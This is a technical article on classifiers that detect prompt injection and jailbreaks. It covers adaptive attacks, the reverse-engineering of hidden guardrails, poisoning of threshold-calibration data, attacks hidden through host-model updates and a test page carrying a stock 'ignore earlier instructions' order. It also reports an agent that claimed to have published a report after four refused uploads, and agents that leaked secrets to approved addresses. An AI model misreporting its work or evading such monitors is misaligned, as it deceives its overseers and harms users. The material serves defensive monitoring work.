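In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) try to detect new attack methods by running a statistical alarm on a series of attack prompts. Adding the alarm to Prompt Guard 2 or MTK raised by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were escalated. They built the series from known attack methods, so this result doesn't show how quickly new methods appear in practice.

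Neither approach transfers easily to an assistant that reads web pages. Active monitoring starts from a harmful answer, and the hidden comment on the travel site doesn't produce one. A filter for violence or self-harm wouldn't flag a summary of the user's chats. A similar monitor for indirect injections would need to start from suspicious actions, such as an unexpected web request.

### Attacks on one classifier in particular

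Defences have done badly in adaptive tests, in which researchers fit their attacks to the defence. According to Fomin and to Huang and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% on some whose developers had reported near-complete robustness. Later papers report effective attacks on newer defences and detectors.

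Researchers have studied this problem for longer in malware detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over time and found that retraining on new samples was the best way to keep up with ordinary changes in software. But an attacker with full access to the detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time, and one without access 88.5%. Training the detector on deliberately altered malware reduced the attacker's success to almost nothing but did little to help the detector keep up with ordinary changes. A method that combined the two types of training worked well against both attackers and ordinary changes.

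The percentages may be very different for prompt classifiers, because prompts are not programs. Still, the experiment shows why good results from weekly retraining, like those in *JailbreaksOverTime*, are not evidence that a classifier can resist a targeted attack. A classifier may keep up with public jailbreaks for months and then fail completely against one attacker who targets it.

A targeted attack may soon spread beyond the person who created it. If someone publishes a prompt that a popular classifier misses, anyone can use it against every assistant that runs the same version. A widely downloaded classifier is therefore a more attractive target than an obscure one of the same quality.

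### Open or private weights

When a publisher puts a classifier's weights on a hub, attackers can download them and test prompts on their own machines, where nobody else can see the failed attempts or limit their number. Meta acknowledges in its model card for the first Prompt Guard that, because the model is open, attackers may write inputs to mislead it.

Meta released it anyway, partly so that developers could decide which inputs count as malicious in their application. Meta recommends training the model further on local data, and says that developers can do this without a graphics card. An open classifier can also run on the operator's own machine, so private emails don't have to go to another company. Researchers can test it without asking permission, and the comparisons by Liu, Biswas, and Shire and Kim all depended on this. Those comparisons revealed errors that the publishers' own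 tests had not.

The case for private distribution is that it makes an attacker's work slower and easier to notice. If the classifier runs only on the publisher's servers, every test is a request that the publisher can count, limit or investigate. The publisher may also see real attacks, which it needs for retraining.

The software company Comet distributes its Opik Guard model privately. According to Comet's *Prompt injection model*, it has 1.5 billion parameters and is available to business customers, who need a token from Comet to use it. The model runs on a graphics card in the guardrails server. Customers who run that server themselves each hold a copy of the weights that could leak, and Comet wouldn't see attacks tested on a leaked copy.

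Comet says it tests Opik Guard on attacks from a different source than the training data, which is the right kind of test, but its page gives no results. Comet also claims that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack "every time". No classifier can guarantee that, because the same score corresponds to a lower chance of an attack when attacks become rarer. Only people with a token can measure how far off the claim is, whereas anyone could if the model were open.

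Secrecy also protects a classifier less than one might expect:

- *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that access to an open classifier made attacks on hidden ones more effective.
- In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), a substitute model closely imitated the hidden safety filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Its AUC was between 0.86 and 0.96 even on a type of attack that it had not trained on.
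- *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that attacks developed on one defended language model succeeded 63.9% of the time on a related model that the attacker could only query. Attacks developed on two unrelated model families never succeeded.

The last result concerns language models trained to resist injections, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. If it also holds for classifiers, a private one is best protected when it has little in common with public ones. Many private classifiers have a lot in common with public ones, because developers often start from DeBERTa or another publisher's finished classifier.

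For most operators, a classifier's error rates on the text their assistant reads probably matter more than whether the classifier is open. An open classifier lets them measure those rates before they adopt it. They can also train it further and keep the new weights private. The main benefit of doing so is better accuracy on their own text. Keeping the weights private adds only a little protection, because attacks developed on the public version may well still work.

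## How should new versions be released?

Publishers retrain classifiers to keep up with new attacks, and some operators train them further on their own text. Either way, any measurements the operator has made of the old classifier's errors may not hold for the new one. In 2024, Protect AI wrote that such models are cheap enough to train that updates could come weekly. Few operators could repeat all their measurements every week, so publishers should state what has changed in each release and make it easy to return to the previous version.

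### What counts as a version

The weights are only one part of a version. A change to any of these parts can change verdicts:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The publisher retrains the model or converts it to 8-bit integers |
| Tokenizer | Someone replaces Meta's modified tokenizer with Microsoft's standard one |
| Preprocessing | The plugin removes extra spaces or cuts long texts differently |
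| Threshold and calibration | The default threshold moves from 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Plugin code and libraries | The maintainer shortens a time limit or adds a second detector |
| The assistant's plugin interface | A hook that could block text can now only observe it |

Some of these changes come from people who don't work on the classifier. According to *Agent Guard Plugins*, version 5 of the Transformers library rejects a setting that developers used to pass when loading one type of model. A plugin that still passes it can't load its classifier, and if the plugin also fails open, the assistant runs unprotected.

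Replacing a generative judge can have a similar effect. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested models that reason before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and two other models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts because they used up the limit first. A maintainer who switched to such a judge and kept the old token limit could disable it, and software that reads an empty answer as a default score would carry on without an error.

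A plugin can identify the whole combination by listing every part with its revision or checksum and computing a checksum of the list. If the plugin logs this checksum with each verdict, the operator can tell which verdicts came from the same version.

### Two cases of unclear identity

Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M as "Version: 2", last updated in July 2024. This is the original Prompt Guard; Prompt Guard 2 came out nine months later. The version number presumably refers to revisions of the catalogue entry. A developer looking there for "Prompt Guard, version 2" could easily install the older and much less accurate model.

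Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, got contradictory results from the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. When they ran it directly, it labelled a made-up text resembling an SSH key as harmless, with 99.4% confidence. When they ran it through LlamaFirewall, Meta's guard software, the same text got an attack score of 0.997 and was blocked. Different thresholds can't explain this, because the scores themselves differ.

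LlamaFirewall removes some of a text's spacing and rebuilds it before scoring, which may have caused the difference. The two runs may also have used different weights or tokenizers. Singh and Srinivasa couldn't separate these possible causes because they hadn't recorded the revisions, the files' checksums or the text as changed by LlamaFirewall. In their main experiments, they did verify the checksum of the test agent's language model before each run.

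### The default branch or a pinned commit

Every upload to a Hugging Face repository creates a commit, and the commit's hash identifies the exact state of all the files. The main branch points to the newest commit. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a developer can load a specific version of a model by setting `revision` to a branch, tag or commit hash. If the developer doesn't set it, the library loads the main branch.

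Suppose a plugin loads the latest version of its classifier from a model hub, and the publisher uploads new weights on Tuesday. An operator who installs the plugin on Monday gets the old classifier, and one who installs it on Wednesday gets the new one, although both have the same plugin version. The first operator's classifier may also change when the assistant restarts, because Transformers normally checks the hub for newer files.

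If a new version is uploaded while a plugin is downloading the model, the plugin could get files from both versions. According to a forum post, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Transformers appears to prevent this by looking up the commit first and fetching the model's remaining files from that commit. But plugins usually load the tokenizer and the weights in separate steps, so the two could still come from different versions if an upload happens between those steps.

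Pinning, which means specifying a commit hash, prevents these silent changes. A tag is not enough because the publisher can move it to a different commit. The maintainer has to pin the tokenizer as well as the weights. Some classifiers need pins in two repositories. For example, srallaba's *Jataayu · Prompt-Injection Detector · v0.1* is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only on top of a particular Qwen language model. A change to either repository could change the scores.

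*Agent Guard Plugins* describes its classifiers as pinned, but its sample code for loading them directly doesn't specify a revision. The developer uploaded V3.2 to the same two repositories as V2, so anyone using that code would get the new weights without choosing to upgrade.

Pinning also delays fixes. When the developer replayed a set of prepared adversarial prompts, all of them got past V2. Only 2.4% got past V3.2's default model and 31.3% got past the DeBERTa model. An operator with V2 pinned would keep this weakness until the maintainer changed the pin and the operator installed the update. (The fix is partial, since a fresh attack by someone with the weights still succeeds nearly every time.)

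Pinning is still the better default for a plugin. An unpinned plugin gets harmful changes as quickly as fixes, before anyone has tested them on the kind of text the operator handles. Pinning delays fixes, but the maintainer can shorten the delay by watching the publisher's repository and testing each new commit. Operators should also keep a local copy of the pinned files in case the publisher deletes them.

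### What version numbers could mean

Software developers often use semantic versioning, which has three numbers, such as 2.1.3. They raise the first (major) number if existing programs may stop working, the second (minor) if they add something compatible, and the third (patch) if they only fix errors. A publisher could adapt this to classifiers:

- Major: the definition of an attack, the labels, the input format or the way to load the model has changed. Maintainers may have to change their code.
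- Minor: the same code still works, but the weights, calibration or recommended threshold have changed, so some verdicts will differ.
- Patch: every verdict on a published test set is the same as before. A corrected model card would qualify, as would a faster file that passed this test.

A plugin shouldn't update its classifier automatically, even though many programs install minor software updates that way. Retraining almost always changes some verdicts, and PIDS-Bench showed that it can also make the old threshold unsuitable.

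The numbers that publishers actually use follow no common rule:

| Release | Publisher's number | Where it appeared | What changed | Number under this scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's second model | v2 | New repository | Most jailbreaks removed from the training data | 2.0.0 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 2 | New repositories | "Injection" label dropped | 2.0.0 |
| *Agent Guard Plugins*' classifiers | V3.2, after V2 | Same repositories | Weights, error rates and arrangement of files | 3.0.0 if old loading code fails, otherwise 2.1.0 |
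| srallaba's Jataayu | v0.1, unchanged | Same repository | Weights and training data | 0.2.0 |

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that very few language models on the hub have a version in their names. One possible reason is that many people adapt a model once and never update it. The study also found that different versions of a model often have separate repositories. This is useful for classifiers because the old model stays where existing plugins load it from.

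Release notes are more useful than version numbers, but readers need to check them carefully. According to the introduction to Agent Guard's V3.2 release notes, both models have a higher false-positive rate than in V2. But the figures further down the page show that the default model's rate fell from 7.4% to 3.2%, and only the DeBERTa model's rose, from 0.8% to 1.6%. The test uses 500 harmless prompts, so if V2's test did too, the DeBERTa model went from four false positives to eight, which could be chance. All these rates are for a threshold of 0.5, but the package's default is 0.4.

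srallaba compares Jataayu's two builds in more detail. The new build caught 90.2% of attacks that claim to come from an authority, up from 22.0%. It flagged 62.5% of harmless texts that refer to their own instructions, down from 77.5%. On one set of jailbreaks, detection fell from 43% to 37%. It is helpful that srallaba published the decline too. But the comparison of authority attacks and harmless texts uses a threshold of 0.5, which srallaba tells readers not to use. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the new build caught only 46.3% of the authority attacks, and there is no matching figure for the old one.

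Jataayu's new build is probably better than the old one, although its headline score fell from 0.853 to 0.828. The old build's training data overlapped with the test set by 41.8%, which inflated its score. A publisher who rejected every update with a lower headline score would have rejected this one.

### Attacks that only the new version misses

A higher detection rate can hide a loss. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks and the new one catches 920, but the new one misses 30 that the old one caught. Comparing the verdicts attack by attack gives:

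| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 870 | 30 |
| Old version misses | 50 | 50 |

McNemar's test looks only at the attacks whose verdict changed. If g is the number gained and l the number lost:

χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5

If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably better overall on attacks like these. The 30 losses could still be unacceptable if they have something in common. If they are scattered among many kinds of attack, they may just result from random differences in training. But if 25 of them are instructions hidden in emails, an operator whose assistant reads email should keep the old version.

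To find out how many losses are normal, the publisher can retrain the old version from a different random starting point and compare the two copies. If each copy also catches about 30 attacks that the other misses, the update probably hasn't introduced a special weakness.

Harmless texts from several sources need the same comparison. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added a detector to an open-source scanner called prompt-shield. The detector lines up each text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It raised F1 on deepset's collection from 0.033 to 0.378 and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts there that the scanner had previously passed. But on the harmless prompts in NotInject, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. A release test with only the deepset prompts would have missed that increase. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of such prompts would still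 flag none in a sample of 56 about 18% of the time.

Machine-learning researchers call a correct answer that becomes wrong after an update a negative flip. One way to reduce these flips, developed for image classifiers, is positive-congruent training. It adds a penalty when the new model departs from the old one's correct answers:

loss = error on the labels + λ × difference from the old model, weighted towards examples it got right

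A larger λ preserves more of the old model's correct verdicts but leaves the new model less room to improve. Averaging several separately trained models can also reduce flips, but it takes more computing power. Neither method guarantees that the new model will catch every attack the old one caught.

An operator can also run both versions for a while and flag a text if either one does. In the example, this would catch 950 of the 1,000 attacks. If each version has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate would be between 1% and 2%.

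### From testing to withdrawal

Before a release, the publisher and the maintainer should run the old and new versions on a fixed regression set of attacks and harmless texts that nobody uses for training. The set should include real tool outputs, texts longer than the classifier's window, attacks that earlier versions missed, and harmless texts that they flagged. If the publisher trains on one of these examples, the publisher needs to replace it, because it no longer shows whether the classifier can handle similar new texts.

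The next step is silent running, in which both versions score the operator's live text but only the old version's verdict affects the assistant. This roughly doubles the computation, but to compare the versions, people need to read only the texts on which the verdicts differ, because an error that both versions make adds equally to their totals. If an assistant reads 2,000 texts a day and the versions disagree on 0.5% of them, people have to read 140 texts over two weeks instead of 28,000.

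Silent running mainly measures false alarms. If 100 texts in a million are attacks, those 28,000 texts would contain about three, far too few to compare detection rates, so operators still need the regression set for that. They can also use the live scores from silent running to choose a threshold for the new version.

A gradual rollout limits the damage from anything the earlier tests missed. The publisher can't easily do this through the hub, because everyone who loads a revision gets the same files. The maintainer can offer the new version to volunteers first, and a company with many assistants can update them in groups. Suppose a company has 1,000 assistants that each read 200 texts a day, and it updates ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, those ten would raise about two false alarms a day. If the new version's rate were 1%, they would raise about 20, which would be obvious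 on the first day. A rise to 0.2% would take a week or two to notice.

The company should assign each assistant a version rather than choose one at random for each text. Otherwise, an attacker could keep resending a message until it reached the version that misses it.

Rollback means restoring the previous version, including its tokenizer, threshold and code. Restoring only the weights would create an untested combination. The operator should keep the old files on the machine and decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as twice the usual number of flags or a sudden rise in scan errors. A rollback also restores any weakness that the update fixed, so the operator may need to restrict payments and outgoing messages until a corrected version is ready.

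Publishers eventually need to withdraw old versions. Hugging Face lets a publisher add a `new_version` field to an old model's card, which displays a banner linking to the replacement. This works for models in separate repositories but is little help when the publisher has overwritten the old version, as srallaba did, because there is no separate page for the banner. The banner also doesn't change which model a plugin loads, so a plugin that loads an old model by name will keep using it.

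Deleting the old files can be worse than leaving them up. New installations of a plugin that pins those files could not load the classifier, and a plugin that fails open would then let everything through. Unless the files are malicious, the publisher should announce a removal date and keep them available until then. The notice should include the affected commit hashes, the reason for withdrawal, the replacement, and whether operators need a new threshold.

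### Classifiers that depend on the assistant's model

An ordinary prompt classifier has its own encoder, so it gives a text the same score whichever model the assistant uses. A probe's scores depend on the model whose activations it reads, called the host. For a text x, a simple probe computes:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

The publisher trains the probe's parameters, w and b, but the host model produces the activations, h(x). If the host's developer updates the model, the probe's scores can change even if w and b stay the same.

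Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a very small change is enough to make such a classifier useless. They trained toxicity classifiers on the internal representations of two Qwen models and added artificial noise. At a noise level of about 0.02, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, the same as random scoring. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so an operator watching confidence might not have noticed the failure.

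This result probably exaggerates the risk from ordinary updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but their formula adds random noise separately in each of about 900 dimensions. The total noise would then be about 0.6 times as long as the original representation, which is a shift of roughly 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

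*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on real updates to two models, with 2,520 combinations in all. After quantization, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning (further training), it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning did much more damage than quantization.

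A classifier's false-positive rate can change greatly while its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds when the host model changed. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have identified any of the 18 probes as out of date.

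For example, if harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags about 15% of harmless texts. AUC is unchanged because attacks still score above harmless texts as often as before.

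Resetting the threshold after a host update takes little work. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the old threshold, scores them through the updated host, and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The operator must protect the stored prompts, because a few harmful prompts added to them can raise the threshold sharply. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only ten may score above it. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

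Duan proposes a different repair, which runs the same unlabelled texts through both hosts to learn how to convert the new activations back to the old ones. In Duan's test, it recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all 111 damaged cases. Shire and Kim found that such conversions often leave the false-positive rate wrong. With one of their two methods, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. An operator who uses this repair should therefore also reset the threshold.

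The probes in these studies detect things like harmful requests and private information, so the exact rates may not apply to prompt injection. But a prompt-injection probe would also depend on its host, because every probe reads the host's activations. The plugin should record which revision of the host the publisher tested, and should not use the probe's results with any other revision until someone has rerun the regression set. That set needs labelled attacks as well as harmless prompts. Shire and Kim showed that an attacker who controls the host's update can make a probe miss one category of harmful prompts without changing its AUC or false-positive rate enough to trigger either of their label-free checks.

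## How can an operator tell that the classifier still works?

A classifier that passed every release test can still stop working on the operator's machine. Operators usually notice false alarms, because a page goes missing or a task stops. But a missed attack looks the same in the log as harmless text, and nobody labels what the assistant reads, so operators have to rely on indirect signs.

### Random review and its alternatives

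Take again the assistant that reads a million texts, of which 100 contain attacks. If the classifier catches 90, there are 10 missed attacks among roughly a million passed inputs. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of those inputs, chosen at random:

expected number of missed attacks found = 10,000 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.1

Reviewers who read about 10,000 texts would have about a 10% chance of finding even one attack that the classifier missed. At 30 seconds per text, that review would take 83 hours. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 260,000 texts.

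If an operator randomly reviews 10,000 of the million texts that the classifier passed and finds no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in the million. Since the classifier caught 90 attacks, its false-negative rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 77% (300 out of 390), which is too wide a range for random review to be a useful measure.

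Reviewers learn more per hour from texts that already stand out, so they can start with the ones the classifier flagged. Reading these shows what share of the alarms are real, and a sudden rise in false alarms means that the traffic or the software has changed. But flagged texts don't include the attacks the classifier missed. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harmful text a classifier misses looks like ordinary passed traffic, so the number of blocks stays the same.

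Operators can easily find false alarms among the blocks that users override. Counting overrides underestimates the number of false alarms, because people only override blocks that they notice and mind. If a plugin silently drops one hotel review out of ten, nobody will object. Users may also override correct blocks and let real attacks through, especially when the instruction is in a part of the page they can't see, so somebody should read the overridden texts before treating them as harmless.

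Reviewers can find attacks that the classifier missed by working backwards from suspicious tool calls. If the assistant sends data to an unfamiliar address or changes a protected file, reviewers read everything the assistant had read before that. This method finds only attacks that the assistant obeyed, and only if the resulting action looks suspicious.

An attacker's action can look normal. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a coding agent could upload reports to an approved service, and a planted instruction told it to send a secret to the same service. A guard that checked destinations reduced the harmful runs from 7 of 14 to 2 of 14. In both remaining runs, the agent sent the secret to the approved address, so an alert for unfamiliar addresses would also have missed the leak.

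Singh and Srinivasa measured harm from the resulting files and requests, not from the guard's log. Their detector still missed three encoded leaks in a later experiment, which they found only by decoding the requests. The agent's own account was also unreliable. In another test, the system refused four uploads, and each time the agent wrote that it had published its report.

### Counters for plain faults

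Many failures have nothing to do with attackers. An operator can find most of them by keeping a few counters and sending harmless versions of known attacks (known-attack probes) through the live system.

| Fault | Counter | Known-attack probe |
|---|---|---|
| The hook no longer fires | Texts scanned ÷ texts the assistant read, for each tool | A test page fetched with each tool |
| The model didn't load | Load errors, and the checksum of the model in use | A test attack at every start |
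| Requests time out | Timeouts, grouped by text length | A long test page at a busy hour |
| The plugin cuts off the text | Tokens scanned ÷ tokens received | The same attack at the start, middle and end of a long page |
| The plugin reads an empty answer as safe | Answers without a valid score | A test attack under the usual token limit |

An operator has to compare the first counter with a number from outside the plugin. *Agent Guard Plugins* logs every scan in a database, and its dashboard shows the last 200 inputs, or about two and a half hours of traffic for an assistant that reads 2,000 texts a day. But the log contains only texts that reached the classifier. If an update breaks the hook, the log gets shorter, and an operator could mistake that for a quiet day. If the assistant recorded 2,000 tool results and the plugin recorded 1,400 scans, 600 texts went unscanned. Operators who switch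 the log off for privacy should still keep the counts.

Changing the model can also change how much text the plugin scans. The alternative classifier in *Agent Guard Plugins* accepts only 512 tokens, far fewer than the default. An operator who switches to it for its better benchmark score may stop scanning the end of every long page. If the operator tracks the ratio of tokens scanned to tokens received, they would see it drop the same day.

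A missing classifier is harder to notice when a fallback takes its place. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system for patients who write in Kinyarwanda. When no model was available, an early version used a keyword matcher, which caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers give no percentages because they hadn't saved the script that produced them. They removed the matcher, and the system now returns an error that tells staff to assess the patient themselves. A plugin with keyword rules behind its classifier could fail in the same way. The rules would still block crude attacks, which could make the classifier seem to be working, so the log should record which component gave each verdict.

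Operators should count each kind of failure separately. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a tool that checks coding assistants' prompts for confidential data, distinguishes four kinds and blocks the prompt in each case: no answer within ten seconds, an answer the software can't parse, a service error, and a verdict it doesn't recognise. A single total of blocked prompts would mix these failures with real detections.

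Singh and Srinivasa tested a guard that sent 18 tool calls to a language model acting as a judge and blocked all 18. Only six of these blocks were based on the judge's verdicts. In the other 12 cases, the software found no valid verdict in the judge's answer and blocked the call as a precaution. When the researchers replayed the 18 calls at the guard's limit of 256 tokens, the same 12 failed, with eight empty answers and four incomplete ones. At 2,048 tokens, the judge returned a valid verdict every time. In the original runs, the guard's scanner also returned "unknown" for 3,654 of 29,868 assessments, about 12%. These counted as neither errors nor verdicts.

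When a classifier returns no answer, attacks get through if the software treats a missing answer as safe. In Leong's tests, three reasoning-model judges gave no valid scores under a 16-token limit. With 500 tokens, at least 99 of 100 answers were valid, and the scores separated attacks from harmless prompts perfectly. Leong's software had read empty answers as a score of 1.0, so some models at first appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. A default of 0 would have let every attack past these three judges under the 16-token limit.

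A token limit that is only slightly too low is harder to detect. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give valid scores for half of the harmless prompts, and about 117 for half of the attacks. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve puts the share of harmless prompts with valid scores at over 99%, but only 13% of attacks got one. An operator who tested the judge with a greeting would conclude that it worked. The attacks were also longer and had strange endings, so their harmful content may not be why they needed more tokens. Either way, the test text should resemble an attack.

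Sometimes the model gives a verdict, but the software reads the wrong part of the output. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard model that produces two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the label probabilities at the first token, they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. They now also record the total probability of the two labels. Suppose "safe" has a probability of 0.0003 and "unsafe" 0.0001. "Safe" is more likely, but the total of 0.0004 shows that the model wasn't giving a verdict at that position. At the right position, the total should be close to 1.

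The simplest safeguard is to log a third outcome for scans that produce no valid answer. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks of AI agents' work, uses the outcomes PASS, REJECT and INCAPACITY. A check may return INCAPACITY only if somebody called it incorrectly or a reference file is missing or unreadable, never because the work is empty or malformed. A plugin could apply a similar rule by recording "no valid answer" separately from "harmless" and treating a page that is too long or garbled to scan as suspicious, since its author may have made it that way deliberately.

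### Running a known-attack probe

A probe should take the same route as a real attack, unlike the typed chat message in Citadel Guard's installation test. A better probe works as follows:

1. The operator sets up a web page with a stock order to ignore earlier instructions and add a nonsense word to the answer.
2. The assistant fetches the page with its usual tool.
3. The operator checks that the log contains the scan, the expected score and the flag, and that the nonsense word isn't in the answer.

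The operator should compare each test text's score, as well as its verdict, with earlier results. The same model file on the same processor should give the same text almost exactly the same score, so a lower score on an obvious attack means something has changed, even if the plugin still flags the attack. A test text that normally scores just above the threshold is more sensitive, because a small drop in its score changes the verdict.

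Probes are good at finding faults that stop every scan but poor at finding occasional ones. If 10% of scans time out, a single probe has a 10% chance of timing out, and the operator needs 22 probes for a 90% chance of seeing at least one timeout. The timeout counter would reveal the problem within a few hundred ordinary texts. A probe also tests only an attack that the classifier could already detect, so a year of successful probes is no evidence about whether it detects new ones.

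### Score-drift alarms

An operator can also watch for changes in the scores themselves. A score-drift alarm compares recent scores with a reference set from a time when the classifier was working well. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x:

D = largest value of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) | over all x

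Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20, and the recent ones are 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.

| x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

The largest gap is at 0.20, so D = 0.6. Two samples of five scores from the same source differ by at least that much about 36% of the time, so this result means little. With 100 scores in each sample, the gap exceeds roughly 0.19 by chance only 5% of the time. An alarm that recalculates D after every input has many opportunities to go off by accident, so it needs a higher threshold. Leong set the threshold by running 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

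The formula also sets a limit on what the alarm can detect. If a share a of the traffic is new, with score distribution G, and the rest is unchanged:

F_recent − F_reference = a × (G − F_reference)

G and F_reference can differ by at most 1, so D can't exceed a, the share of texts that are attacks, apart from random variation. With 100 attacks per million texts, a is 0.0001, so an alarm with a threshold near 0.2 can't detect them, even if every attack scores 1.

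Leong's main experiment used much larger changes. It included 800 tests, one for each combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of changed text, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each test stream started with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 changed ones. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm went off only after the switch and stayed silent on a matching stream with no switch. The mean delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100. Every changed stream eventually set off the alarm, so the failures were alarms that came too early or on the unchanged stream.

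Leong acknowledges that these results don't measure whether an alarm can detect a loss of accuracy. The changed prompts were mostly harmful, so the streams switched from harmless text to attacks. Scores could rise because the classifier recognised the attacks, which would set off the alarm while the classifier was working well. One set of changed texts had harmful passages inside long harmless ones, and the test software cut the texts off so early that only harmless text remained in 200 of the 300. The detection rate on this set was still between 78% and 95%, depending on the classifier.

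The paper is also a preprint by one author, and the current version lists nineteen corrections. One fixed an error in how the software handled identical scores, which are common near 0. Leong repeated all 800 tests after that fix, and the detection rate rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%. Still, the results need independent confirmation. The classifiers were also built to detect harmful requests, not instructions hidden in web pages.

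False alarms are the more immediate problem. Leong set a threshold on one collection of harmless prompts, then tested it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Operators should therefore take reference scores from their own traffic, and preferably keep separate ones for emails, web pages and database records. Otherwise, receiving more email than usual could set off the alarm.

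Alarms that accumulate evidence over time can detect smaller changes. In a simulation by Leong, the ordinary alarm with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of the changed streams only once attacks made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the normal average, reached the same detection rate when attacks made up 4%, but it took about 930 inputs. It may be unreliable on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

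Sandoval and Topcu tested a more gradual change, in which a new category of harmful content grew from nothing to 30% of the traffic over 19,000 inputs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on the classifier's scores detected all 100 simulated campaigns and raised no false alarms in 90 control runs. But at the median first alarm, the new content already made up 13.4% of the traffic. At that rate of growth, about 570 harmful items of the new kind would have arrived by then.

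An operator can't tell from an alarm what went wrong, so somebody has to label a sample of recent texts before deciding whether to retrain. In Sandoval and Topcu's simulation, this took a median of 600 labels per episode. After each successful repair, they added the new content to the reference. In two of five sequences of campaigns, a later campaign raised no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful material. An operator who updates the reference should also keep comparing scores with the original one.

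### Confident misses

Score alarms are worst at detecting the attacks that matter most, which are the ones the classifier misses. Biswas found that missed attacks usually score close to 0, as most harmless texts do. Suppose half of the reference scores are at or below 0.002. Suppose also that 10 of the last 100 inputs are missed attacks that all score 0.002, and that the other 90 have the same distribution of scores as the reference. The share at or below 0.002 rises from 50% to 55%, so D is only 0.05, which is too small to set off the alarm.

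Reviewers who read only the texts the classifier is uncertain about would also miss these attacks. Widening the range of scores they review to include 0.002 would bring in at least half of all harmless texts.

Leong tested the alarm on 22 prompts that an automated search had altered until one DeBERTa classifier scored them as harmless. The alarm on that classifier's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, a different classifier, gave most of the same prompts high scores, and an alarm on its scores went off in 14 of 40 runs. The test was small because every run reused the same 22 prompts, and the software cut off the altered part of four of them.

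A classifier's internal state may contain information that its score doesn't. Sandoval and Topcu trained a small model to read a classifier's internal state and predict whether its verdict was wrong. Across three safety classifiers and two datasets, the small model caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. A version that used only the score caught less in every comparison. The method requires labelled examples. It also requires access to the classifier's internal state, which an operator has with an open model but usually not with a remote service. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on harmful conversations, not prompt injections.

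### Second-classifier checks

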